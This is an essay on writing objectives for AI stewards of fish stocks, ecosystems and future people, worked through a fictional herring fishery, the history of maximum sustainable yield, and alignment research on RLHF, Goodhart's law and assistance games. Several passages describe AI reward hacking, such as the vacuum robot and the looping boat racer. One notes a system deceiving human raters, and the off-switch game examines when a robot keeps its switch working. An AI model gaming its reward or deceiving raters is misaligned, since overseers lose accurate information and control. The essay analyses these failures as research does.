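# Setting objectives for AI that stewards animals, ecosystems and future people

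## The problem: a steward whose beneficiaries cannot object

A steward makes decisions on behalf of a beneficiary, the person or thing whose good it should serve. The steward may be a person, a government agency or an AI system. Most AI systems today serve people who can complain. Someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can ask again, press the thumbs-down button or stop using it. But an AI system could also set catch limits for a fishery, control the feed and ventilation in a poultry barn, decide how much water a dam releases into a river, or plan the storage of waste that will stay dangerous for thousands of years. Fish, hens, rivers and people not yet born cannot tell the system that it has misjudged what is good for them.

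An objective states what an AI system should achieve, in a form that lets someone score its performance. The usual ways of setting one rely on replies from people, but animals, ecosystems and future people cannot reply. For example, a fisheries agency might ask an AI system to set the yearly catch from a herring stock for the good of the herring. A stock is a population of fish that managers treat as one unit, and its biomass is the total weight of its living fish.

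### Writing a reward, or learning one

The agency could write the objective itself. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to score highly on a numerical reward, which alone defines good and bad events for the system, as Gabriel explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Nobody can write a formula for everything that is good for herring, so the agency would pick a proxy, a measurable substitute, and biomass is the obvious candidate.

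Proxies go wrong even in simple settings. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Gabriel describes a system that learned to play a boat-racing game for points and scored well by circling forever, without finishing the race. A person watching either machine for a minute would see the mistake. A system that maximised herring biomass might recommend culling the seals and cod that eat herring, which could leave a crowded, underfed stock that still scores very well.

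The alternative is to learn the reward from people's judgements, which is useful when people can recognise good behaviour but cannot define it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a system at work, and asked which they preferred. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the answers. It gives each clip a total reward R, and the predicted chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

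exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

If A's total is one point higher than B's, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the recorded choices, while the system practises using the current rewards. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task nobody had a formula for, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

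This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps for language models. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between its answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model. Developers now combine RLHF with other methods, including training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

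### Goodhart's law

A learned reward is still a proxy. According to Lambert, when a model is optimized too hard against it, the reward model's score typically keeps rising while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines. This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975.

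*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) lists four kinds of failure under Goodhart's law, from a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The proxy may match the goal imperfectly, so that choosing the highest score partly means choosing the largest error (regressional). *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players on height alone. Pursuing the proxy hard may push the world into conditions where it no longer tracks the goal (extremal), as when herring are packed more densely than any past survey recorded. The proxy may correlate with the goal without causing it (causal). For example, adding hatchery fish to a polluted lake raises the count but doesn't reduce the pollution. Other parties may also game the measure (adversarial), as when a crew throws small fish overboard before inspectors weigh the catch.

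How much harm follows depends on how large the rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak. If extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, and more common than extreme values of the goal, then among the highest scores, a higher score goes with a worse outcome. This model assumes that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) and found the same kind of effect when extreme values of both are rare. When extreme errors are common, they could construct a case of over-optimisation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the Goodhart effect in trained systems across a wide range of environments. For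 the herring system, the agency would need to know how wrong biomass can be in the worst cases, and it cannot learn this from complaints because herring cannot make them.

### Assistance games

A different approach assumes that the system is uncertain about the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define what researchers now call an assistance game, in which two players, a person and a machine, receive the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity, θ, that only the person knows. The machine begins with probabilities for the possible values of θ and updates them by Bayes' rule as it observes what the person does.

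In their example, a person and a machine make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, and the machine initially treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The person goes first and can make two items. Suppose she makes two staples if θ is below a third, two paperclips if it is above two thirds, and one of each in between. When she makes two staples, the machine infers that θ lies between 0 and a third, and acts on the average of that range, a sixth. It can make either fifty of each item or ninety of one, so it makes ninety staples.

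Until recently such games involved a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, scaled them up to building houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible designs. In one case their assistant built the walls too high, the human player broke a single block, and the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. It could infer the height from one broken block only because it had a model of how people act when they want a given house. A comparable model for herring would have to predict how herring behave when a policy is good for them, which the agency does not know.

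### What the system loses without a reply

The first issue is error detection. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their comparisons between clips at the start of training. As the system improved, it reached situations the early clips had not covered, and the reward model captured only part of what people wanted. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless volleys. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the system learns.

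People could do that for the herring system too, by comparing forecasts of the stock under different catch limits, but they would be choosing what looks good for herring to a person. Chatbots have a similar gap because, as Lambert points out, RLHF assumes that paid raters' judgements match what users will want. But chatbot users provide a second check when they regenerate answers, close the tab or write something angry. Raters also make systematic mistakes. Laidlaw and colleagues note that a system can fool them into approving unhelpful actions, and that training on their approval then encourages deception. If raters approve a plan that harms the fish, the mistake lasts until a survey happens to measure the harm.

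The office-supplies game gives a numerical example of how updating fails. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that once the machine can expect no more information about θ, its best policy is to act on its average estimate. If the person makes no move, that average is a half, and the machine makes fifty of each item, worth 50 in total. If θ is actually a sixth, ninety staples would have been worth 75. The machine then loses a third of the achievable value and receives no information that would reveal the loss.

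Watching the beneficiary does not always help either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a robot that helps a person build one of two block shapes. If the person's move is equally likely under both goals, the robot's belief does not change. Similarly, herring flee a net whether their good lies mostly in long lives, in large numbers or in a quick death, so their flight does not help a steward choose between these. The robot can also start out too confident. If it interprets each move only as work on the task, and initially gives the wrong shape more than a two-thirds chance, it will build that shape whatever the person does. The paper's remedy is for the person to choose moves that teach the robot which shape they want, and for the robot to interpret the moves that way. Herring cannot do the person's part, because they do not know that a steward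 is interpreting their behavior.

The remaining loss is refusal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three options: carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth 4 or −6 to her. Acting at once is worth −1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 2, because she allows the good plan and stops the bad one. An uncertain robot therefore gains by leaving its off switch working, as long as the person knows her own interests and acts on them. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth −0.5. A random switch-off carries no information about the plan, so waiting for it never beats the better of the other two options. The paper gives the example of a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who should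 not have an off switch because a toddler's refusal carries little information.

A later analysis, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), proves that with an imperfectly rational person the robot will keep its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what she wants. In the herring case the robot can easily be uncertain, but the herring cannot give an informed refusal. Somebody else has to hold the switch, and the robot's reasoning holds only if that person knows what is good for herring and decides on that basis. A minister who overrules a cut in the catch because boats are lying idle gives the system real information about fishermen, but not about herring. Some legal systems appoint guardians, people or bodies with authority to act for a party that cannot act for itself, partly to fill this role.

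Better learning algorithms do not remove the difficulty. Gabriel argues that someone must still decide which people a system learns values from, and that those people's existing choices may be mistaken. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, observes that in predictive policing the communities most affected have the least opportunity to correct the model. Those communities can at least protest, sue and vote, which animals, ecosystems and future people cannot do.

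### Three kinds of beneficiary

Animals, ecosystems and future people are silent in different ways, and a stand-in has different evidence to work with in each case.

| Beneficiary | Signals | What the signals leave open | Possible stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Behaviour and physiology: choices, calls, injuries, stress hormones | Any verdict on a policy | Vets, welfare scientists, keepers, advocates |
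| Ecosystems | Measurements: biomass, species counts, river flow, water chemistry | Whether an ecosystem has interests at all | Ecologists, public agencies, local communities, legal guardians |
| Future people | None | What they will want, and who they will be | Present citizens, parliaments, courts, dedicated commissioners |

Animals come closest to playing an assistance game. A hen that can walk onto either of two floors will show which she prefers, and a system can learn from her choice. But she cannot choose between two breeding programmes, or say whether a better floor makes up for a shorter life. Faunalytics' *The Overlaps Between Artificial Intelligence & Animal Welfare* summarises work that divides the task into extracting animals' values and aggregating them. A system that extracted each hen's values perfectly would still need a way to weigh a million hens against each other, or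 against the people who eat the eggs. *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls for AI developers to weigh human prosperity explicitly against animal flourishing and conservation, and recommends using structured assessments of animals' physical and mental state to do so.

Data on an ecosystem can be better than data on any wild animal, since a gauge can record a river's flow every few minutes for decades. But people disagree about what the data are evidence of. A fall in the flow may be bad for the river itself if the river has a good of its own. Otherwise, the fall matters only to the fish, birds and people who depend on the river, and a steward should measure how they fare.

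Future people will certainly have interests, and some are easy to guess, such as their need for food, water and a tolerable climate. But the system starts from guesses like these, and future people cannot correct them in time because they can object only after the decision has been made.

### What fisheries can and cannot show

Fisheries and conservation agencies have pursued numerical targets on behalf of beneficiaries who cannot object for about a century. They specify a desired biomass or a fishing rate, which is the rate at which fishing removes fish relative to the size of the stock. Many have aimed at the maximum sustainable yield, in theory the largest average catch that a stock can supply indefinitely. They have kept such targets through changes of government, technology and climate. Outsiders can use survey and catch records to compare what managers believed at the time with what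 later evidence showed. Some of the failures, such as the collapse of the northern cod off Newfoundland, are among the best documented in environmental policy.

An error can also stay hidden. Suppose surveys put the herring at 200,000 tonnes and the agency allows a catch of 40,000, a fishing rate of about a fifth a year. If the true biomass is 100,000 tonnes, the boats are taking two fifths, but the agency still calculates a fifth.

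The comparison is imperfect because agencies set most fishery targets for the benefit of fishermen, who can object. A catch limit that held up for fifty years would count as a success but show little about how the fish had fared. The fisheries record is therefore good evidence on whether a steward can measure a population that cannot object and keep to a target, but much poorer evidence on whether the target reflected what was good for the population. Conservation targets are better evidence on this question because agencies set them at least partly for the sake of the species.

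Agencies also differ from trained optimisers. Reinforcement learning tends to exploit every available way to increase reward, as Lambert stresses, while an agency bargains, delays and often settles for less than its target allows. A proxy that did modest damage when an agency pursued it could do more when an AI system does. But officials and ministers have their own interests, whereas in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' account, an AI system goes wrong only because it lacks information about what people want. The collapse of a stock is therefore weak evidence about how to write an objective if it happened because ministers gave in to lobbying, and much stronger evidence if managers were honestly trying to meet their target.

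## Stating who is to benefit and what is good for them

An agency that tells an AI system to protect the herring may want each herring to suffer less, the stock to persist, the surrounding sea to stay intact, or boats to keep landing herring for another century. The instruction doesn't specify which, and these goals conflict, so the designer has to choose between them or rank them before setting any numerical targets.

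### Four answers

The case for putting individual animals before stocks is that only individuals feel pain, such as when a herring suffocates on the deck of a boat. In Project Syndicate's *If fish could scream* (2010), the philosopher Peter Singer argues that commercial fishing causes suffering on a vast scale, and that people should find humane ways to catch and kill wild fish or find alternatives to eating them. But welfare is hard to add up across species. Anima International's *What would an animal aligned AI be aligned to* cites estimates by the research group Rethink Priorities, whose 90% range for a shrimp's capacity for pleasure and suffering runs from zero to slightly more than a human's. Depending on the true value, a system that maximised total welfare might prioritise shrimps over almost everything else or ignore them.

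Conservationists usually want populations and species to persist. An extinct species can't be replaced, whereas a herring stock can replace a dead fish within a few years. Michael Soulé, a founder of conservation biology, wrote in *What Is Conservation Biology?* (1985) that the untimely extinction of populations and species is bad, and he distinguished this from concern for the welfare of individual animals. It is harder to say why a species matters if its members suffer or do harm. A reader commenting on *What would an animal aligned AI be aligned to* asks whether conservation should ever take priority over welfare, and gives the example of preserving screwworms, flies whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals, for no positive ecological purpose.

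Aldo Leopold, an American forester and ecologist, made the best-known case for valuing whole ecosystems. In *A Sand County Almanac* (1949) he judged actions by whether they preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the community of living things. A practical argument for this view is that harm to one species can affect others. *Position: AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) gives the example of warmer seas that change which animals eat which, so that jellyfish multiply and clog the cooling intakes of coastal power plants. A steward that monitored only one species would miss this. But in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) the philosopher Tom Regan called Leopold's view "environmental fascism" because it would let a steward sacrifice individuals for the good of the community.

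Other people value fish, species and seas for their uses. *Should fishing opponents be happy about overfishing*, an essay by Brian Tomasik on Reducing Suffering, quotes the filmmaker George Duffield, who wants overfishing to end because he would like to eat sushi in 30 or 40 years' time. An advantage of human uses is that people can state them, argue about them and complain when a steward gets them wrong. These uses also give the people who could empty the sea a reason not to, but this protection lasts only as long as the use does. If a stock grows by 2% a year and a bank pays 5%, an owner who cares only about money makes more by catching every fish and banking the proceeds.

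### An ecosystem has no preferences to satisfy

A sceptic may object that an ecosystem cannot be a beneficiary. Gabriel lists six things an AI system could align with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, or values. A river gives no instructions and has no intentions. It makes no choices that could reveal a preference, and there is nothing it would want if it were better informed. The sceptic also disputes that it has interests.

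I find the objection strong against the first four items on the list, but it does not settle the last one. A conservator can restore a painting well or badly even though the painting wants nothing. Gabriel observes that an approach based on interests can overlook the intrinsic value of the environment, which an approach based on values can include. He adds that an AI system would in practice align with people's beliefs about value, so the standard for a good river would come from people.

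Stating what is good for an ecosystem matters most when it has more than one stable state. The Reducing Suffering essay quotes a study of a sea where populations of small plankton-eating fish collapsed. Jellyfish became abundant, predators declined, and the ecosystem may have settled into a new stable state. Measuring these changes cannot establish that the earlier state was better, so a designer who wants to protect "the ecosystem" has to say which condition counts as healthy and who decided that.

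### One stock, several verdicts

These goods conflict even in a single imaginary herring stock. Suppose its carrying capacity is 1,000 tonnes and its growth rate is 0.4 a year, so it grows by almost 40% a year when it is small and more slowly as it gets larger. The standard growth model predicts that, at a constant fishing rate, the stock settles at the following levels.

| Fishing rate (per year) | Biomass (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) |
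|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 900 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 100 |
| 0.36 | 100 | 36 |
| 0.4 or more | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agency cuts the fishing rate from 0.36 to 0.2. Biomass rises from 100 to 500 tonnes, which a conservationist sees as a recovery. The yearly catch rises from 36 to 100 tonnes, which pleases the fishermen. But someone concerned with individual fish sees far more killed. If a herring weighs 200 grams, the number killed goes from 180,000 a year to 500,000. (The real increase would be somewhat smaller, because fish live longer and grow larger when boats take a smaller share.)

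Even this last verdict depends on whether one counts the total number of herring that die in nets or the risk to each fish. More herring die in nets, but the share of the stock that does so each year falls from 36% to 20%, so each herring is less likely to die in one. Other species are also affected differently. Five times as many herring means more food for cod, seals and seabirds, but also more herring eating copepods, which are tiny crustaceans.

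The answer also depends on when the policy is assessed. In the first year after the cut, boats take only 20 tonnes because the stock is still small. When the model is run year by year, the catch stays below the old 36 tonnes for five years, and the total killed since the cut doesn't exceed what the old rate would have killed until the tenth year. Someone evaluating the policy after five years would conclude that it had spared 44 tonnes of fish.

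The two zeros in the last column are more worrying. If the agency told an AI system only to minimise the number of herring that people kill in the long run, either closing the fishery or wiping out the stock would achieve this.

### The argument that sustainable fishing kills more fish

Tomasik imagines an activist called Fred, who wants people to kill as few animals as possible over the long run and does not count natural deaths. Fisheries managers often try to maximise the long-run catch, which Fred wants to minimise. The Reducing Suffering essay gives a theorem that, in the standard model, if a stock is at or below half its carrying capacity, catching one more fish now never increases the long-run catch and may reduce it. Managers who want the largest long-run catch would make up for the extra fish by leaving one more in the water later. If they don't, the smaller stock produces fewer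 new fish. In the herring example, a stock of 100 tonnes adds 36 tonnes a year and a stock of 99 tonnes adds about 35.7, so taking an extra tonne reduces that growth by about a third of a tonne for each year that nobody replaces it.

The essay gives some evidence for this from outside the model: fish populations and catches both increased after areas off Hawaii were protected. But the argument applies only to overfished stocks, which are about 30% of the world's stocks according to the older United Nations estimate the essay uses. If the agency instead cut the rate from 0.2 to 0.04, biomass would rise to 900 tonnes and the catch would fall to 36 tonnes, and Fred and the conservationist would both be pleased.

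The most important reply concerns what people eat instead. When large fish become scarce, boats turn to smaller species, so the same weight of food requires more deaths. Fish farms also expand, and some of them feed wild fish to farmed ones. Tomasik works through an example in which eating one extra fish from an overfished stock reduces later catches of that species by two. If people eat S other fish in their place, the net change in fish killed is

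1 − 2 + S = S − 1.

Eating the fish therefore reduces killing only if S is less than one. He supposes that eating a fish from a healthy stock leads to two deaths in total, so eating an overfished one leads to more deaths than that if S is more than three.

Bycatch, the other animals that nets catch by accident, could make overfishing either better or worse. Boats on a depleted stock may drag their nets for longer to catch the same weight, which increases bycatch, but if they give up on the stock, the bycatch there stops too. Overfishing also leads governments to create protected areas and catch limits, which undo part of its effect. Tomasik is unsure whether overfishing is good or bad overall, but leans towards thinking it somewhat bad, mainly because of fish farming.

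The conclusion changes again if natural deaths count. A fish stock near its carrying capacity produces many young that starve, so someone worried about all suffering in the wild may prefer a smaller stock. In Reducing Suffering's *Wild caught fishing affects wild animal suffering*, Tomasik finds it plausible, though not completely clear, that people who buy fish should buy unsustainable kinds. He would still err on the side of eating none.

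The replies about substitution and bycatch weaken the case for welcoming overfishing, but they rely on effects on animals outside the fished stock. An AI system that counted only the herring killed in one fishery would leave out farmed salmon, smaller fish and bycatch. Whoever writes its purpose has to decide whether those animals are beneficiaries too.

### Direct and social alignment

So far the system has belonged to a public agency. If a fishing company ran it, the company's goals might differ from everybody else's. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call a system directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to others. It is socially aligned if it pursues what society as a whole wants, counting the welfare of everyone its actions affect. A system that fills the company's boats by emptying a shared stock is directly aligned but not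 socially aligned. Economists call the harm to other boats an externality, an effect on people who have neither agreed to it nor been compensated. Korinek and Balwit discuss laws, taxes and impact assessments as ways to deal with such harms, and also want society to impose some norms on AI systems directly.

Herring are affected, but they cannot agree to anything. The widest group Korinek and Balwit consider is humanity at large, so in their framework animals count only to the extent that people care about them. A socially aligned steward would stop protecting herring if the public lost interest in them. Someone who thinks herring matter for their own sake needs to write that into the purpose separately.

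Korinek and Balwit's account is more helpful on disagreement. No general voting method turns individual rankings into a complete and consistent ranking for society unless one person dictates it. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask a system to follow only the rankings on which people broadly agree. In the herring example, fishermen and conservationists agree that a fishing rate of 0.2 is better than 0.36, because it gives both a larger catch and a larger stock. They disagree about whether 0.2 is better than 0.04. Fred rejects even the first ranking, since it means more killing, so requiring unanimity would leave the system with no instruction. Korinek and Balwit also allow a standard of near-universal agreement. Under that standard, if few people share Fred's view, the system must not overfish, and politics has to settle the remaining disagreements.

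### How recent papers include animals and ecosystems

Guidance on AI ethics mostly leaves out animals and ecosystems. Pérez-Ortiz cites analyses in which only 16–26% of guidelines explicitly address non-human life, environmental sustainability or ecological systems. Guidelines seem to address animals specifically even less often. *I Spent 167 Hours Mapping the AIxAnimals Ecosystem* reports a 2026 study by Coghlan, Parker and Lederman, which found that the major guidelines virtually never mention them. Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align* argues that this omission is a moral choice rather than a technical one, because the principles that guide training determine which harms a system learns to avoid.

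The most direct proposal is *AI Alignment: The Case for Including Animals* (Tse, Moret and colleagues, 2025), which Singer co-authored. It holds that people should prevent harm to animals when this does not involve significant costs, and that developers should therefore give AI systems at least a basic concern for animal welfare. One advantage of this principle is that nobody has to work out how many shrimps count as much as one person. But it is little help in managing a fishery, where sparing the herring may cost a town its income.

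An essay from Anima International arranges possible purposes for AI on a scale from broad principles, such as compassion and fairness, to specific outcomes, such as replacing all animal farming with meat grown from cells. The essay expresses over 98% confidence that placing almost no moral weight on animals is an error, but only about 85% confidence in telling AI systems to reduce suffering and increase happiness. Current training methods cannot reliably convey these differences in confidence, so the essay recommends looking for the smallest set of general values that would still be good for animals. This advice is for very capable AI systems with wide powers. Designers can be more specific with a system that only sets catch limits, because it makes one kind of decision.

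Developers should not leave the model to decide who counts. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) describes two changes to language models, one that removed the effects of safety training and one that steered the models towards claiming consciousness. Both changes raised the amount of mind that models attributed to animals least, and pushed the amount they attributed to chatbots and other technology furthest above what people attribute. After the first change, the models still attributed less mind to animals than people do on average. Developers can train for concern deliberately, as *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) does by teaching models to associate a helpful assistant with compassion towards animals.

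For ecosystems, the proposals tend to set limits on what AI may damage. Pérez-Ortiz wants developers to treat the integrity, resilience and limits of ecological systems as design constraints in their own right, rather than infer them from effects on people. She uses self-driving cars to show how a narrow purpose can mislead. The technology cuts a car's operating emissions by about 21% on average, but self-driving electric cars may emit about 8% more than ordinary electric ones over their whole life, counting manufacturing, infrastructure and extra travel. *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence* (Gaffney, Luers and colleagues, 2025) proposes steering AI towards planetary stability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that AI built in an economy devoted to endless growth would learn to pursue growth, so the economy itself needs better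 goals first.

These aims are too broad for running a fishery. A system can't work out from "planetary stability" whether to set the fishing rate at 0.2 or 0.04, and the aim doesn't cover how herring die. Pérez-Ortiz makes the more usable suggestion that, where people disagree about values, designers should compare options on each value separately. In the herring example, every rate above 0.2 gives a smaller stock and a smaller catch than 0.2, so anyone who cares only about stock and catch can rule out those rates and choose one between 0 and 0.2.

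### What a statement of purpose must contain

A usable statement specifies who the beneficiaries are, what is good for them, and which trade-offs the steward may and may not make. For the herring system, it might read as follows.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Beneficiary | The herring in this stock, for their own sake; the seabirds, seals and cod that eat them; the towns that fish them |
| The good | A stock that persists and can feed its predators; a quick death for the fish that boats catch; a steady income for the towns |
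| Trade-offs allowed | Lower catches for some years so that the stock can recover; more herring killed in total, if the stock is larger and each fish is safer |
| Trade-offs forbidden | Shrinking the stock to reduce the number killed; culling predators to raise the herring count; accepting a serious risk of collapse for any gain in catch |

Fred would reject the second permission, and the agency should say openly that it has decided against him. If the agency leaves this out, the system or its programmers will decide the question without telling anyone.

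A prohibition also differs from a heavy penalty. If the agency counts a collapse as 1,000 tonnes of lost catch, the penalty would allow a collapse in exchange for 1,001 tonnes. Gabriel describes rights as claims that resist this sort of adding up, and he warns that they may be hard to guarantee in a system that learns by maximising a reward. The most promising technique he mentions requires designers to specify every constraint in advance, and even then the system tends to respect them only approximately. The forbidden trade-offs therefore need the most exact wording.

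Drafters can test a statement by asking several people to use it to rank the fishing rates in the herring example. With the statement above, they should all reject 0.4, which destroys the stock, and probably 0.36, which leaves little for the seals and cod. They may still disagree about 0.04 and 0.2, but they would now be arguing about how much herring the predators need and how much income the towns can give up.

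## Turning a purpose into a target: maximum sustainable yield

A statement of purpose sets out what an AI system should protect and which trade-offs it should refuse, but the system still needs a numerical target. Fisheries agencies have usually started from the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), which comes from the same growth model as the earlier table of herring fishing rates.

### Where the number comes from

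When a stock is small, each fish has plenty of food, and the stock grows by a roughly constant proportion r each year. As it nears its carrying capacity K, the biomass at which an unfished stock stops growing, food and space run short and growth slows to nothing. The logistic model puts both effects into one formula. For a stock of biomass B,

yearly growth = rB(1 − B/K).

Growth is zero when there are no fish, and zero again when the stock reaches K. The slope of the curve, r(1 − 2B/K), is zero at B = K/2, so the stock adds most weight at half its carrying capacity. Boats that take exactly the growth each year leave the stock the same size, so the largest catch they can repeat forever is

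MSY = r × K/2 × (1 − 1/2) = rK/4.

The matching fishing rate is this catch divided by the biomass, (rK/4) ÷ (K/2) = r/2.

The imaginary herring stock has a carrying capacity of 1,000 tonnes and a growth rate of 0.4. At 500 tonnes it adds 0.4 × 500 × 0.5 = 100 tonnes a year, and boats can take those 100 tonnes by fishing at a rate of 0.2.

Pauly and Froese (2020), in *MSY needs no epitaph*, trace the growth formula to the mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst in 1838 and its use in managing fisheries to the American biologist Milner Schaefer in 1954. Gulland and Boerema (1973), in *Scientific Advice on Catch Levels*, point out that the model treats a population as a single unit, without distinguishing young animals from old, and assumes that only fishing disturbs it.

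### One error under two rules

The agency can turn the MSY into an instruction by fixing either the catch, at 100 tonnes a year, or the fishing rate, at a fifth of the current stock each year. If its estimates are right and the stock is at 500 tonnes, the boats catch the same amount either way.

Suppose scientists overestimate the growth rate by 10%, putting it at 0.44 instead of 0.4. The calculated MSY rises to 110 tonnes and the matching rate to 0.22. If the stock starts out unfished, the two rules have these results.

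| Year | Biomass with a fixed catch of 110 (tonnes) | Biomass with a fixed rate of 0.22 (tonnes) | Yearly catch at the fixed rate (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 220 |
| 10 | 616 | 495 | 109 |
| 20 | 500 | 457 | 101 |
| 30 | 384 | 451 | 99 |
| 35 | 280 | 450 | 99 |
| 40 | 0 | 450 | 99 |

The stock can never add more than 100 tonnes in a year, so a fixed catch of 110 tonnes exceeds its growth at every size. At 500 tonnes, the stock loses only 10 tonnes a year, but its growth slows as it shrinks, so the losses increase until no fish are left after about 40 years. Under the fixed rate, the catch falls along with the stock until the stock reaches 450 tonnes. At that size, the boats take 99 tonnes a year and the stock adds 99 tonnes, so the stock stops shrinking. Under this rule, the same mistake reduces the catch by 1% instead of eliminating the stock.

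The fixed-catch rule eventually wipes out the herring, but for almost 25 years it leaves more of them in the sea than the fixed-rate rule does. In year 20 it would still look like the better rule, because both the stock and the catch are larger under it.

A fixed catch can destroy a stock even when the estimate of its maximum sustainable yield is exactly right. Gulland and Boerema credit a colleague, Y. Fukuda, with pointing out that one poor breeding year is enough. Suppose boats take exactly 100 tonnes of herring a year and bad weather cuts the stock from 500 tonnes to 450. The stock then adds only 99 tonnes in the next year, so it shrinks by one tonne, and in the model it is gone after 45 years. A smaller fixed catch is safe only if the stock is large enough to begin with. At 90 tonnes a year, an unfished stock would settle at about 658 tonnes, but one that had already fallen below 342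 would be destroyed.

A survey error can hide the true rate under a fixed-rate rule, as in the first herring example. If surveys overstate the biomass by half, a planned rate of 0.2 is really 0.3, and the stock settles at 250 tonnes instead of 500. Errors of this sort contributed to the collapse of the northern cod. A fixed rate therefore depends less on a correct estimate of the stock's growth and more on frequent, unbiased counts. For most stocks this is a good trade, since an agency can repeat a count every year. But designers of an AI steward should check what each form of the instruction does when its numbers are wrong before they spend money on making the numbers more accurate.

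They also need to define the yield they are asking for. Gulland and Boerema give a simplified version of the decline of Antarctic fin whales, in which the population falls from 120,000 in 1960 to 70,000 in 1965. Whales join the hunted population at age five, so the recruits of 1965 are the offspring of the larger 1960 population and number 8% of 120,000, or 9,600. Natural deaths are 4% of 70,000, or 2,800. Whalers could therefore kill 6,800 whales that year and leave the population unchanged. But if they hold the population at 70,000, the same calculation allows a catch of only 2,800 by 1970, because there are then fewer parents. A system told to take "the sustainable catch" could justify either number. According to Gulland and Boerema, loose definitions like this were part of why the International Whaling Commission's scientists kept changing their estimates of the permissible catch.

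### How the target became policy

Governments adopted MSY before anyone had published the mathematics for calculating it. *A Historical Analysis of the Collapse of Pacific Groundfish* (Oreskes and Finley, 2007) traces this history through American and United Nations archives, starting in 1936, when Japan proposed a scientific study of the salmon in Bristol Bay, Alaska. The US Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, replied that American fishermen had held back to conserve the salmon and would lose the benefit if Japanese boats joined in. There was considerable evidence that the Americans were overfishing the salmon. In 1945 President Truman declared that the United States could set up conservation zones off its coasts. Latin American governments took this as a precedent for claiming their own waters, where American boats caught tuna.

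The State Department thus wanted to keep foreign boats away from Alaska while keeping Latin American waters open to American boats. Wilbert Chapman, who handled fisheries there, set out a policy in a speech in December 1948, which the department published the following month. *United States Policy with Regard to High Seas Fisheries* (Chapman, 1948) gives the aim as "the maximum production of food from the sea on a sustained basis". Chapman illustrated it with a hump-shaped curve of catch against fishing intensity. Fishing too much, to the right of the peak, wastes fish. Fishing too little, to the left, also wastes them, because the surplus dies of natural causes without feeding anyone.

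Pauly and Froese note that Chapman never gave a reason for the shape of his curve, and they explain why it was convenient. The American fleet wanted Pacific tuna, which was on the left side of the curve, where restricting the fishery would be wasteful. Japan wanted Alaskan salmon, which was on the right, where newcomers would do harm.

The goal became international in 1955, when forty-five states met in Rome at a conference on conserving the living resources of the sea. Oreskes and Finley describe how plans for a Latin American meeting alarmed American officials, who had the United Nations take it over. They say the officials also moved the meeting to Europe to dilute the Latin American presence and took control of the agenda. Chapman attended as an adviser to the American delegation, though by then he was director of research at the American Tunaboat Association. The United Nations' *Report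 of the International Technical Conference* (1955) gives the principal objective of conservation as "the optimum sustainable yield", so as to secure a maximum supply of food and other products.

The delegates were much less united about who should decide. They voted 18 to 17, with 8 abstentions, to recognise that coastal states have a special interest in the fish near their shores. They then voted 21 to 20 that they were not competent to consider a proposal from Cuba and Mexico on the position of those states. Some delegates wanted coastal states alone to control conservation near their coasts, provided their measures maintained the existing ecological system. That condition would have given fisheries a different objective, closer to what an ecologist might write for a steward today. Chile, Ecuador and Peru recorded reservations.

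The report was more favourable to countries that were already fishing a stock. It argued that where these countries had used research and regulation to keep the stock near its maximum yield, newcomers would produce no extra food and would threaten the conservation programme. It cited a North Pacific treaty between Japan, Canada and the United States, under which a country without a substantial fishery on such a stock agrees not to fish it.

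The U.S. State Department judged in its secret bulletin, *Current Economic Developments*, that the results "substantially reinforce the US position". Finley and Oreskes (2013), in *Maximum sustained yield*, found that the department also feared that limits on fishing could lead to limits on the passage of military vessels.

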